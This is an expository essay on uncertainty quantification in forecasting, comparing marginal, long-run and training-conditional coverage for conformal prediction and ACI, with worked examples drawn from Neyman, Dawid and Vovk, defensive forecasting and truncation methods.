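One of Neyman's examples shows why a user might want more than a coverage rate. A statistician has ten independent observations, drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper limit, and wants a 90% interval for that limit. One method gives an interval from 1.54 to 2.86 times the average observation, and another gives an interval from the largest observation to 1.26 times that observation. In 100 simulated experiments, each method's interval contained the limit about 90% of the time.

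If nine of the observations are 20 and the tenth is 100, the average is 28 and the first method returns an interval from 43 to 80. But the upper limit cannot be below 100, so anyone who looks at the data can see that this interval is wrong. About one sample in a hundred gives an impossible interval like this. The 90% rate is still correct, but nobody should rely on it for such a sample. Neyman preferred the second method because its intervals are more precise, so even he judged methods by more than their success rate.

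His refusal to discuss single cases is also harder to defend in forecasting. The income of Londoners in 1935 is a fixed number, so a given interval either contains it or does not, whereas tomorrow's price is not yet determined. In a probability model, today's set can have a training-conditional coverage of 60% or 97%, and a forecaster would want to know which if there were a way to find out. A defender of long-run coverage can avoid the question only by not using a probability model, in which case today's set either covers the price or misses it.

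A defender of long-run coverage has a better reply, which is that marginal coverage does not solve the single-case problem either. In the shuffled-card example, once 99 cards were known, each set was certain to cover or certain to miss. Marginal coverage is also an average, so the disagreement is about what to average.

Marginal coverage of 90% is a probability over imagined repetitions of the whole history. The data and any random tie-breaking vary between repetitions, and so do the threshold and prediction set computed from them. Long-run coverage of 90% means that, over time, the prediction sets contain the outcome in about 90% of the rounds that actually take place. This doesn't require randomness, so the outcomes can be a fixed list of numbers and the method a fixed rule.

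Suppose an electricity trader pays a 50-dollar penalty for every hour the price falls outside her interval. Over 10,000 hours, ACI with a 90% target, a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.005 allows at most 1,021 misses, so she pays at most 51,050 dollars. Marginal coverage of 90% in every hour gives no such limit. The earlier method that chooses at random between always covering and always missing has this marginal coverage, but it leaves her with a one-in-ten chance of paying 500,000 dollars.

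Long-run coverage can be a more useful guarantee than marginal coverage for someone who faces many rounds with equal stakes. It is of little use to someone who will make one large purchase on a date fixed in advance, because a method with perfect long-run coverage may be certain to miss on that date. Marginal coverage bounds the probability of a miss on that date.

### One history

The statistician Philip Dawid gave a more radical argument for judging forecasts by what happened. In the 1980s he proposed a "prequential" approach to statistics, a word he made from "predictive" and "sequential". Its central rule, which Dawid and Vovk (1999) call the weak prequential principle in *Prequential probability*, is that an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts she issued and the outcomes that followed, not on how she would have forecast after other outcomes.

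Dawid and Vovk illustrate the principle with two forecasters who hold different theories. One believes that each value is half the previous value plus noise, and the other believes that the values after the first are independent with mean 2. Every outcome turns out to be 4, so both issue the same forecast in every round after the first, a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Before the series began, however, the probability of a value of 4 or more in a given later round was 0.027% under the first theory and 2.3% under the second. This gap comes entirely from forecasts that neither forecaster made, so under the principle we should ignore it.

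Marginal coverage depends on unrealised histories in the same way. A record of forecasts and outcomes does not determine it, and the observed frequency of coverage need not approach it. Dawid and Vovk give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The marginal probability of heads is 1/2 on every toss, but the share of heads converges to the coin's bias, which may be 0.8. Likewise, a forecaster whose fixed threshold happens to cover 87% of outcomes will observe 87% coverage in the long run, even if the marginal coverage is 90%.

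*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) applies this thinking to banking, and recommends asking whether a model has achieved its purpose instead of whether it is correct. Its example is a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 probability forecasts between 1972 and 1976. Events he gave a particular probability happened about that often, so he was evidently doing a good job, whatever his method.

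In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid himself called the principle "rather vague" and more of a meta-principle. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) describes him as having "bravely argued" that might-have-beens, the outcomes that could have occurred but didn't, should not matter. They do matter to someone choosing a method for a new series, because the new data will differ from the old. Even ACI's guarantee concerns might-have-beens, since it holds for every sequence that could have occurred. The principle is therefore more useful for judging a finished record than for choosing between guarantees.

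The principle also does not single out the hit rate. The Chicago forecaster passed a stricter test, which compared forecasts with outcomes separately at each stated probability. The prediction sets themselves count as evidence under the principle, so a judge may take into account that nine in ten of them are infinite.

Dawid and Vovk also propose testing interval forecasts by betting. A forecaster who claims that each set has at least a 90% chance of covering should be willing to sell a ticket for 10 pence that pays one pound if the set misses. In the example with growing errors, ACI's long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but its first 23 sets all miss. A gambler who starts with one pound and spends half of his capital on tickets each round has more than 27,000 pounds after six rounds.

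The defender can correctly answer that ACI assigns no probability to individual sets. But Dawid and Vovk use the hit rate to test a claim about each round. ACI passes this test by construction, so its hit rate is no evidence for such a claim.

### Which rounds to average over

A frequency depends on which cases are counted. Von Mises defined the probability of death at 40 as the death rate in a large group of healthy men of that age, but each man also belongs to narrower groups, such as miners or smokers, with their own death rates. This is the reference-class problem. A forecaster could, for example, measure coverage over all rounds, only peak hours, or only the hours that follow a price spike.

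The choice can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 of the trader's 10,000 hours are peak hours, in which a miss costs 500 dollars instead of 50. With 1,000 misses, coverage over all rounds is 90% regardless of when they occur. If the misses are spread evenly, 100 of them fall in peak hours and the total cost is 95,000 dollars. If all of them fall in peak hours, the total cost is 500,000 dollars.

Neyman could average over all his intervals because each had the same probability of being right. Dawid and Vovk get a similar result by requiring more than one average. If a forecaster claims 99% coverage, they require a long-run frequency of at least 99% over all rounds and over every subsequence that a rule selects in advance using only the past, such as peak hours or rounds that follow a miss. Under exchangeability, conformal prediction with random tie-breaking passes this test for every rule based on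 past hits and misses, because its misses are independent. ACI is not guaranteed to pass. In the growing-errors example, a rule that selects only the rounds with finite sets gives a subsequence with zero coverage.

The requirement cannot apply to every rule written after the fact, because some rule always selects exactly the rounds that the method missed. Dawid therefore restricted his definition of calibration to computable selection rules, as *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) notes. Infinitely many rules remain, and a forecaster with a finite record can check only a few. Groups of rounds that more closely resemble tomorrow also usually contain fewer rounds. A trading year has about 50 Mondays, on which a 90% method should miss about five times, and far fewer Mondays after a crash.

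The reference-class problem is thus an objection to the long-run coverage that ACI provides, but not to judging validity by frequencies in general. A defender of long-run coverage can name the groups of rounds that matter and require the right coverage rate in each, but she then concedes that the overall rate is not enough.

### A limit and a finite record

Long-run coverage is a limit, so it is compatible with any finite record. A method could miss 10,000 times in a row and cover 90% of outcomes after that, and its long-run coverage would still be 90%. If no one can observe the limit, why should it matter?

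Probability guarantees face a version of the same objection. If misses are independent with probability 0.1, then 10,000 misses in a row are still possible, and dismissing them requires a further principle. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, connects probabilistic theories to the actual world through Émile Borel's "single law of chance", that events with a sufficiently small probability do not happen. Neyman likewise said that applications of his theory depend on the empirical assumption that frequencies in real experiments approach the calculated probabilities.

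ACI needs no such assumption, because its bound for finite numbers of rounds rules out a run of 10,000 misses at the trader's settings. This is an advantage over a guarantee that holds only in the limit, and in one respect over a probabilistic guarantee. But the bound only partly answers the objection, because it is weak over periods as short as a trading year.

### Three claims about long-run coverage

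Discussions of validity often conflate three claims about long-run coverage: that it is a useful safeguard, that it is necessary for validity, and that it is sufficient for validity.

There is a strong case for treating long-run coverage as a safety net, because ACI still limits the total number of misses if the model fails or the distribution changes. This is close to the view of Angelopoulos and colleagues, who generally expect no more without distributional assumptions. It is also compatible with Barber and Tibshirani's view that the guarantee is weaker than that of standard conformal prediction.

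Long-run coverage is a weaker guarantee than the original theory as a whole, which under exchangeability also delivers independent misses. But marginal coverage alone does not imply long-run coverage, nor the reverse. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, prove a related result for four standards of prediction, including marginal coverage and a standard based on average loss over time. For every pair, they construct a system that meets one standard and fails the other. They conclude that endorsing one standard does not automatically commit an analyst to the others.

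Dawid and Vovk call agreement between forecasts and frequencies a "necessary requirement" for probability forecasts, and they justify their test of interval forecasts in the same way. Suppose every set has a training-conditional coverage of at least 90%. If we score each miss as 1 and each hit as 0, then subtract the probability of a miss given the past, each difference has mean zero given the past. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so their average over T rounds has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√T), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 rounds. With probability one, long-run coverage is at least 90%. This holds for every process, even if it is not stationary or mixing.

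So a method whose long-run coverage is only 80% cannot have had 90% training-conditional coverage in every round. It may still have had 90% marginal coverage, because dependent misses need not average out. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid discusses a similar case, in which a set of assessed medians had a record that would have been almost impossible if the quantities were independent. One researcher concluded that the quantities were related, since the same person had assessed them all.

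Valid sets must reach the target coverage in the long run, but they need not satisfy ACI's stricter finite bound. If a forecaster knew the true process and used it to give every set a training-conditional coverage of exactly 90%, the number of misses in 10,000 rounds would still have a standard deviation of 30. It would exceed its expected value by more than 21, the most that ACI ever allows, about one time in four.

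Hardly anyone explicitly argues that long-run coverage is sufficient for validity. Wang and Girolimetto come closest in their terminology. They use "long-run validity" when the miss rate is at most α in the limit, and "exact long-run calibration" when it equals α, but they warn that neither property guarantees coverage at each forecast. Neyman relied on long-run rates more than anyone, but he derived them from a probability in each case and also wanted precise intervals. Dawid and Vovk list the overall frequency as one test among many.

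Their caution is justified, because a method that always returns infinite sets has long-run validity in Wang and Girolimetto's sense, and a forecaster who knows nothing can also achieve the exact target rate. Long-run coverage is enough only for a user who cares about nothing but the number of misses, like the trader with equal penalties.

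## Can a forecaster who knows nothing achieve long-run coverage?

The trader who pays 50 dollars for every miss could announce the interval from 0 to 200 dollars every hour and never pay. A target of 90% makes sense only for someone who is also worse off when intervals are wide, but long-run coverage doesn't limit their width.

ACI's guarantee excludes this trick because it requires the coverage rate to converge to exactly 90%, but that is almost as easy to achieve. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a forecaster can do it by "cheating". On 90% of rounds she outputs the set of all possible outcomes, which always contains the true one, and on the other 10% she outputs the empty set, which never does. Her long-run coverage is 90% on every sequence, and she never has to look at the data.

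Judged by the long-run guarantee alone, this full-or-empty forecaster is better than ACI. If she repeats a cycle of nine full sets and one empty set, her number of misses is always within one of the target. ACI, at the trader's settings, can have up to 21 misses too many or 181 too few. She also misses exactly 50 times in every window of 500 days, so her local coverage, plotted as Gibbs and Candès did for stocks, would be a flat line at 90%.

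### The gap of the average and the average of the gaps

In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) analyse the coin-tossing version from the impossibility arguments. It returns the empty set with probability α and the set of all possible outcomes otherwise, so its probability of coverage is exactly 1 − α in every round.

The defect shows up only after the coin has landed. Let c_t be the probability that the set at round t covers, given the past data and the forecaster's own random choices. Liang and colleagues contrast two ways of averaging:

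- the gap of the average is the absolute difference between the average coverage probability over T rounds and 1 − α;
- the average of the gaps is the average over the same rounds of the expected value of |c_t − (1 − α)|.

For the coin-tossing forecaster, the gap of the average is zero. But c_t is 0 with probability α and 1 with probability 1 − α, so the expected gap in each round is

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α),

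which is 0.18 for α = 0.1. Gaps of opposite sign cancel in the gap of the average but not in the average of the gaps, so the gap of the average is never the larger of the two. A method with small gaps in most rounds therefore has nearly the right average coverage, while the reverse can fail as badly as it does here.

The sum of the expected gaps over all rounds is the cumulative conditional coverage error, which Liang and colleagues call "training-conditional cumulative regret". After 10,000 rounds, it is 1,800 for the coin-tossing forecaster. For split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data with continuous scores, it is at most about 109, which we get by summing the per-round bound from Gui and colleagues. The coin-tossing forecaster's error grows in proportion to T, while the bound for split conformal prediction grows like √T.

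This measure can identify the coin-tossing forecaster only because it conditions on the coin. Given the past data alone, that forecaster has training-conditional coverage of exactly 90% in every round. The measure also requires outcomes that are random given the past, and Liang and colleagues assume independent data. On a fixed sequence, every set has a coverage probability of 0 or 1. A forecaster who knew each day's price in advance and returned a one-cent interval around it would therefore have a gap of 0.1 in every round, because its coverage would be 1 instead of 0.9. This measure cannot replace long-run coverage for a forecaster who wants to assume nothing about the data.

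### Marginal coverage has the same defect

The objection applies to more than ACI. The coin-tossing forecaster has exact coverage at every step, both marginally and given the features, whatever process produces the data, and her misses are independent. Classical conformal prediction guarantees less, and only for exchangeable data. Requiring marginal coverage at every step rules out only the fixed cycle of nine full sets and one empty one, because every tenth set is certain to miss.

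Conformal prediction becomes this forecaster if the score is unrelated to the outcome, because its coverage guarantees don't require any relation between the two. Suppose the score in each round is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, the same for every candidate outcome. The prediction set then contains either all candidates or none. These scores are exchangeable whatever the data are, so with 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, split conformal prediction returns the full set with probability exactly 90%. ACI with this score also switches between full and empty sets, and its long-run coverage is still 90%.

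A defender of long-run coverage can therefore reply that validity and informativeness are separate requirements, and that one guarantee shouldn't be expected to provide both. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that researchers usually prove coverage and measure set size empirically. On this view, the full-or-empty forecaster is valid but useless, while ACI applied to a good score is also informative, because its sets narrow when the model's errors shrink.

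The reply is right about the two demands, but a good score protects split conformal prediction better than it protects ACI. With i.i.d. data and many calibration points, the split conformal threshold settles near the correct quantile of the scores. An online rule such as ACI can degenerate even with an excellent score if its step is too large.

If quantile tracking starts with a threshold of 0 and uses a step of 2,000 dollars on scores between 0 and 200 dollars, its first set contains only the forecast itself and misses unless the forecast is exactly right. After that miss, the threshold jumps to 1,800 dollars and then falls by 200 after each hit, so the next nine sets cover every possible price. The threshold then returns to 0 and the cycle repeats. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) calls this behaviour uninformative. Yet the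 bound on the error in the miss rate is 1.1/T here, compared with 101/T for a step of 2 dollars. Choosing the step by the long-run guarantee alone would therefore favour the largest one available and produce a full-or-empty forecaster.

A milder form of this problem occurs on real data. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on American Express share prices with a 95% target. A variant of ACI that combines several step sizes covered 95.6% of outcomes with a median width similar to its competitors', but at least a tenth of its sets were infinite. Their own method covered 93.2% without any infinite sets. They conclude that coverage alone is "a meaningless metric" and plot it against the average size of the sets.

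Average size does expose the full-or-empty forecaster, whose sets average 180 dollars when prices lie between 0 and 200. But a forecaster judged on coverage and average size can do best by concentrating her misses on turbulent days. Suppose half of all days are calm, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 dollar, and half are turbulent, with errors spread evenly between −10 and 10. Covering 90% on both kinds of day takes an average width of 9.90 dollars. Covering every calm day and only 80% of turbulent ones gives the same overall coverage with an average width of 9 dollars.

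### Calibrated forecasts

Statisticians had a similar argument about probability forecasts decades earlier. A weather forecaster is calibrated if each probability she announces matches the frequency of rain on the days she announces it. The Chicago forecaster passed this test. A weaker requirement is that her average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) calls this being "unbiased in the large". Long-run coverage is similarly weak because it compares one stated rate with one overall frequency.

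A forecaster can meet the weaker requirement on every sequence with a simple rule. She announces 100% if the number of rainy days so far exceeds the sum of her past forecasts, and 0% otherwise. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that this rule amounts to repeating the last outcome, so if it rained today, she announces a 100% chance of rain tomorrow. Her forecasts are as wrong as possible whenever the weather changes, but their sum never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one.

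Calibration at each announced value is harder to achieve, but it still does not imply accuracy. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^{2/3} Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, give the example of a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. A forecaster who announces 100% throughout the first half and 0% after that is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who announces 50% every day.

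In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considered a forecaster who assigns a probability to every possible sequence of weather and obtains each forecast by conditioning on the past. He proved that she must be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated. This certainty follows from her own probabilities, whether they are right or wrong, so it is not evidence that she knows anything about the weather.

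David Oakes proved in 1985 that no forecaster of this kind is calibrated on every sequence. Dawid's comment on that paper gave a simple counterexample, which Vovk and colleagues reproduce. In it, rain follows every forecast below 50% and no others.

The counterexample requires the weather to respond to the forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra prevented this in 1998 by letting the forecaster draw her forecast at random after the outcome is fixed. The calibration error is the absolute difference between the number of rainy days and the number the forecasts imply, calculated for each announced value and summed over all values. According to Dagan and colleagues, Foster and Vohra's algorithm keeps the expected calibration error over T days at order T^{2/3} against any opponent, so the average error per day shrinks to zero.

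The economist Sergiu Hart found a short proof that such a strategy exists. For a million days, it runs as follows.

1. Let the forecaster choose among 100 values: 0.5%, 1.5%, and so on up to 99.5%. Suppose first that she knows the opponent's strategy, and hence the probability of rain on each day given the past. She announces the nearest permitted value.
2. Rounding contributes at most 0.005 per day to the total error, or 5,000 over the whole period. Chance contributes at most ½√(100 × 1,000,000), another 5,000, on average.
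3. The forecaster and her opponent are playing a finite game in which one wants a small error and the other a large one. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, she can guarantee the same expected error with a single randomised strategy, chosen without knowing what the opponent will do.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore keep her expected calibration error to one percentage point per day. The minimax theorem also implies that knowing the opponent's strategy would not improve the best worst-case guarantee, though it may help against a particular opponent.

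### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A stricter test could check calibration separately on Mondays or on days after rain, for instance, but Ehud Lehrer proved in 2001 that a randomising forecaster can pass large families of such checks at once. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the details of the test hardly matter. If a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and accepts correct forecasts with probability at least 95% whatever the true process, then an ignorant forecaster can randomise to pass it with a probability of about 95% on every sequence.

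The reasoning is the same as in Hart's proof. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could announce the true probabilities and pass with probability 95%. By the minimax theorem, some random choice of forecasts does as well without that knowledge. The argument does not depend on what the test measures, so a forecaster who knows nothing could also pass a cleverer test of the same kind.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests with no fixed end, as long as a decision to reject depends only on forecasts for days up to that point. They also showed that there are tests ignorant forecasters cannot pass in this way. These tests use predictions that depend on data not yet observed at the time of rejection, so the forecaster has to provide a theory, not just a forecast for the next day. A judge who follows Dawid's prequential principle looks only at the forecasts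 actually issued, and so cannot run such a test.

Prediction sets are even easier to manipulate than probability forecasts. A weather forecaster has to randomise because she cannot control whether it rains, but the full-or-empty forecaster decides whether each set will cover, so she can pass the test of overall coverage without randomising.

### Defensive forecasting

The minimax argument shows that a strategy exists without providing a practical one. In 2005 Vovk and colleagues introduced a simpler approach, defensive forecasting, in which the forecaster plays against a gambler called Skeptic. They trade tickets that each pay 1 if it rains. Each day, Skeptic states how many tickets he would buy at every price p between 0 and 1, with a negative number meaning that he sells. The forecaster then names the price, which is her probability of rain, and both observe the weather.

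If the number of tickets varies continuously with the price, the forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from making money.

- If there is a price at which he would neither buy nor sell, she names that price and no bet takes place.
- If he would buy at every price, she names 1. He then pays 1 for tickets that return at most 1.
- If he would sell at every price, she names 0, and he gives his tickets away.

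There are no other cases, because a continuous quantity cannot change from positive to negative without passing through zero. For example, if Skeptic buys below 60 pence and sells above it, the forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, and she doesn't need an opinion about the weather to do so.

Many laws of probability correspond to betting strategies that make Skeptic rich if the law fails. If a forecaster keeps him from getting rich, her forecasts therefore obey the law on every sequence. For calibration, Vovk and colleagues combine many bets, each aimed at forecasts near one value. In a simplified version of the resulting rule, the forecaster looks for a forecast at which her past errors cancel out, with more weight on errors from days with similar forecasts.

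The rule withstands Dawid's counterexample even though it does not randomise. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the forecasts converge to 50%. Those above and below 50% remain miscalibrated, but nobody who measures the forecasts with finite precision can detect this.

The forecaster assumes nothing about the process, but she uses its past outcomes, so her forecasts can also respond to patterns in the data. Vovk and colleagues applied the rule to 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the random bits, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the frequency of ones so far. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again, with a pause near 50%, when the ones began.

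### Online quantiles without looking at the data

Perdomo and Recht turn the idea into a general recipe. The forecaster lists the errors she wants to keep small on average and treats them as the coordinates of a vector. In each round, she picks a forecast which guarantees that, whatever the outcome, the new error vector's inner product with the sum of the past ones is not positive. If no error vector is longer than M, the squared length of the sum grows by at most M² per round, so after T rounds the average error vector has length at most M/√T. They describe this as bookkeeping, because the forecaster corrects past mistakes instead of predicting the future.

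For online quantiles, the obvious error to control is the difference between the hit rate and 90%. The recipe then sets the threshold at its maximum if coverage so far is 90% or less, and at its minimum otherwise. Every outcome falls below the maximum and none falls below the minimum, so the sequence of hits and misses is fixed in advance. The rule therefore achieves the target without using any outcomes, and its coverage after T rounds is within 0.9/(T − 1) of 90%.

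This is the full-or-empty forecaster again. Bastani and colleagues presented it as a cheat, but here a general method that works well for other problems produces it when long-run coverage is the only objective. Perdomo and Recht write that the result "definitely has nothing to do with uncertainty quantification".

They repair it by adding more errors to the list, such as the coverage error on particular groups of rounds, which may depend on the features and the threshold. The trick then fails, because coverage is 100% on the rounds with the highest threshold and zero on those with the lowest. The rule instead searches for a point where the weighted sum of past errors changes sign, and randomises between two thresholds on either side of it. This version needs an assumption: the distribution of each outcome must be smooth enough that such a small change in the threshold barely alters the probability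 of coverage. (Correct coverage at each threshold is also the remedy that Bastani and colleagues propose.)

They defend the general method by arguing that bookkeeping produces good forecasts when the evaluation is good. In their example, a forecaster sees the advice of N experts before each round. Over T rounds, defensive forecasting keeps her average squared error at most ln(N)/(2T) above the best expert's, for every sequence of outcomes. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is at most 0.00035. If one expert is accurate, her forecasts will be accurate too, but the knowledge comes from the expert. If all the experts are poor, the guarantee does not make her forecasts any better, and no algorithm can guarantee in advance that one of the experts is good.

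### Good frequencies as evidence of knowledge

These theorems imply that passing a test is almost no evidence of knowledge if the forecaster knew the test and could adjust her forecasts to it. If an ignorant forecaster can pass with probability 95%, even an informed forecaster who is certain to pass is only about 1.05 times as likely to pass as the ignorant one.

Suppose an analyst fixes a model and a threshold in advance, and her intervals cover 90% of the next 10,000 prices. This is evidence that the threshold suits the data, because an arbitrary threshold would rarely give that result. Coverage of 90% from ACI is not evidence of this, because the update rule enforces that rate.

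The theorems also do not show that calibrated forecasts are uninformative. Suppose it rains each day with probability 30%, independently of the past and of the forecast. Then it rains on about 30% of the days on which the forecaster announces any given value. To be calibrated, she must announce values close to 30% on nearly all days, so a strategy that guarantees calibration on every sequence must find the true probability in this example. By contrast, the full-or-empty forecaster can achieve long-run coverage on i.i.d. data by repeating her cycle forever, without her threshold approaching the correct quantile.

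## What does enforcing long-run coverage do to the individual intervals?

A method with a 90% target that misses 100 times in 1,000 rounds has exactly the right coverage, whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. With exchangeable data, the misses would be scattered. If they are consecutive, the sets were useless for a tenth of the period and, since the other 900 rounds had no misses, probably too wide for the rest. At the trader's settings, ACI prevents this, because from a level of 0.1 it can miss at most 23 times in a row before it returns an infinite set. But after a cluster of misses, it restores coverage to the target by widening later sets, whether or not those rounds are hard to predict.

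### Paying back a cluster of misses

Suppose a forecaster's errors for electricity prices are spread evenly between 0 and 20 dollars, so that a threshold of 18 dollars covers 90% of outcomes. She adjusts the threshold directly, raising it by 1.80 dollars after a miss and lowering it by 0.20 after a hit. Then a power station fails, and for 20 hours every error is 60 dollars. All 20 intervals miss, and the threshold climbs to 54 dollars. When the station restarts, the errors return to normal, but the threshold takes 170 hits to fall to 20 dollars, and until then every interval is certain to cover the price.

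Coverage over these 190 hours is 89.5%, although the probability of coverage was zero in the first 20 hours and one in the other 170. The overall figure is close to the 90% target because, whenever the threshold returns to an earlier value, exactly one in ten of the sets in between has missed.

The gaps between the coverage probability and 90% add up to 20 × 0.9 + 170 × 0.1 = 35. If the forecaster had left the threshold at 18 dollars, the total would have been only 18. Tracking would have helped in a longer failure, since the threshold passes 60 dollars after 24 misses.

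ACI works the same way. Its next level depends on past results only through the total number of misses, as Fang points out in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026). With a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, ten excess misses lower the level to 0.05, no matter when they happened or whether a bad model or chance caused them.

Simulations show both the clusters and the wide sets. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* simulated errors whose mean or standard deviation changed abruptly every 800 steps. Coverage failed for a while after the changes, generally by more when the change was larger or the outcomes arrived later. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulated a single change, after which ordinary conformal prediction recovered slowly and covered too rarely. ACI returned to the target coverage, but mainly by enlarging all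 its sets. A method that also adapted its sets to the features returned to the target with substantially smaller sets.

Wide sets after a miss are useful if large errors tend to persist. The delayed-feedback experiments measured this with the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for how far it misses, so lower is better. For i.i.d. Gaussian errors, raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened the score by about 7%, from 4.15 to 4.43, with no gain in coverage. When neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.99 and the overall variance was unchanged, a large step size lowered the score to about 2.3, but coverage also fell to between 83% and 86%. With a correlation of 0.95, the score was still better than in the i.i.d. case, and coverage stayed close to 90%.

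### The price of an exact record

Gui and colleagues work out, for i.i.d. data, how much of this loss is unavoidable and how much is due to the way ACI works. They require a method's coverage after T rounds to be within κT^(−b) of the target, for every T and every possible sequence, where b is between 0 and 1 and κ is a constant of at least 1/2. Equivalently, the number of misses must stay within κT^(1−b) of αT. A larger b makes the requirement stricter. ACI with a fixed step satisfies it with b = 1, so its miss count always stays within a constant distance of αT.

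They compare the method with an ideal forecaster, who knows the distribution of the data and whose sets have a training-conditional coverage of exactly 1 − α in every round. The two disagree in a round if the outcome lies in one of their sets but not in the other. There can be many ideal forecasters, so they use the one closest to the method. If the method makes no random choices, the expected number of disagreements equals the cumulative conditional coverage error.

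Their theorem applies to i.i.d. data with continuous scores. Under the rule, the smallest number of disagreements that a method can guarantee for all such distributions is of order

T^max(1/2, b).

Even without the rule, no method can do better than order √T, because it has to learn the distribution from past data. Split conformal prediction achieves this order. The rule therefore does not worsen the rate when b is at most 1/2, but its effect dominates when b is larger.

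The reason is that even an ideal forecaster's number of misses varies by chance. Over 10,000 rounds with a 90% target, its standard deviation is 30. With κ = 0.5, the rule allows a deviation of 315 misses if b = 0.3, so she will almost never come near the limit. The limit falls to 50 if b = 0.5 and to only 8 if b = 0.7. To stay within 8, a forecaster must often depart from the ideal sets, even if she knows the distribution perfectly.

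To find the size of this cost for b above 1/2, divide the T rounds into blocks of length n.

1. The method's excess of misses over the target must be within the limit at both ends of a block, so it can change by at most 2κT^(1−b) in between.
2. The ideal forecaster's excess typically changes by a multiple of √n. If n is a large enough multiple of T^(2−2b), this is at least twice what the rule allows.
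3. The method must then disagree with her, on average, at least some multiple of T^(1−b) times per block.
4. There are about T/n blocks, which is of order T^(2b−1), so the total is of order T^(2b−1) × T^(1−b) = T^b.

The argument uses only the ideal forecaster's misses, which are independent, each with probability α, because her coverage is exactly 1 − α whatever happened before. Gui and colleagues note that these misses are independent even when the data are not. A strict rule is therefore just as harmful in a dependent series, even for a forecaster who knows the true process.

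### Correcting only at the limit

Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It follows split conformal prediction unless the next hit or miss could break the rule.

- If a miss in this round would take the total above αt + κt^(1−b), the method returns the set of all possible outcomes.
- If a hit would leave the total below αt − κt^(1−b), it returns the empty set.
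- Otherwise, it returns the split conformal set.

They call this truncation. It works with any underlying method and does not require knowing the distribution or the number of rounds. Changing one hit or miss in the underlying method's record changes at most two in the truncated record, so truncation cannot greatly magnify the method's errors.

At the strictest setting, with b = 1, κ = 1/2 and α = 0.1, the rule determines nine of every ten sets, leaving only one to the underlying method. The combined procedure is nearly the full-or-empty forecaster.

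For a less extreme case, suppose a forecaster already knows the correct threshold but uses truncation to keep her number of misses within 10 of the target at all times. By direct calculation, she issues about 220 full sets and 25 empty ones in the first 10,000 rounds. These sets cause about 45 disagreements with the ideal forecaster, roughly as many as split conformal prediction makes over the same period while learning the threshold. After a million rounds, learning has caused about 480 disagreements and truncation about 4,600.

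Enforcing coverage causes far fewer disagreements for a forecaster who worries only about too many misses. Gui and colleagues prove that if the upper and lower limits have different exponents, the smaller exponent determines the rate. She can therefore cap her excess misses at 10 forever and still get the √T rate, if she lets the number of misses fall below target by a multiple of √T or more. In the same example without a lower limit, the cap causes about 15 disagreements in 10,000 rounds and 230 in a million.

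Truncation is less attractive when the data change. Suppose b = 1/2 and κ = 0.5, and the miss count is exactly on target after 10,000 rounds. The standard deviation of the Gaussian errors then doubles. The old threshold now covers only 59% of outcomes, and it hardly moves because the calibration set contains 10,000 old scores. The excess of misses over the target reaches the limit of 50 after about 160 rounds. After that, about three sets in four must contain every possible outcome to keep the excess within the limit. A forecaster who tracked the threshold would instead reach a suitable finite value. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while satisfying the rule.

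### ACI corrects in every round

ACI can obey the same rule if its steps shrink like t^(−(1−b)), but on i.i.d. data it pays more for it. Each hit or miss moves the threshold by a random amount proportional to the step η, which adds variance of order η². The pull back towards the correct threshold removes a share of the existing variance proportional to η. The two balance when the variance is of order η, so the threshold typically misses its ideal value by a multiple of √η. Adding up √η_t over T rounds gives a total of order

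T^((1+b)/2),

which Gui and colleagues prove for b between 0 and 1, provided that the density of the scores is bounded above and away from zero.

The table shows how this compares with the best possible rate.

| b | Best possible order | Order for ACI | Growth in disagreements over 100 times as many rounds: best possible | Growth in disagreements over 100 times as many rounds: ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
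| 0.3 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 | 25 times | 50 times |
| 1 | T | T | 100 times | 100 times |

The difference between the two methods is largest at b = 1/2. They don't differ at b = 1, because any method that keeps its miss count within a constant distance of the target then disagrees with the ideal forecaster in a fixed share of rounds. For every smaller b, that share shrinks to zero under both methods, but more slowly under ACI.

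Gui and colleagues checked these rates in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each, with α = 0.1. The outcomes followed a sine curve plus noise whose spread depended on the feature. The score divided each error by the true spread, so the ideal threshold was known to be 0.9. Truncation with κ = 0.5 kept every run within its limits. With b = 0.3, it added almost no disagreements to those of split conformal prediction, and with b = 0.5 and b = 0.7, the number it added grew at about the predicted rates.

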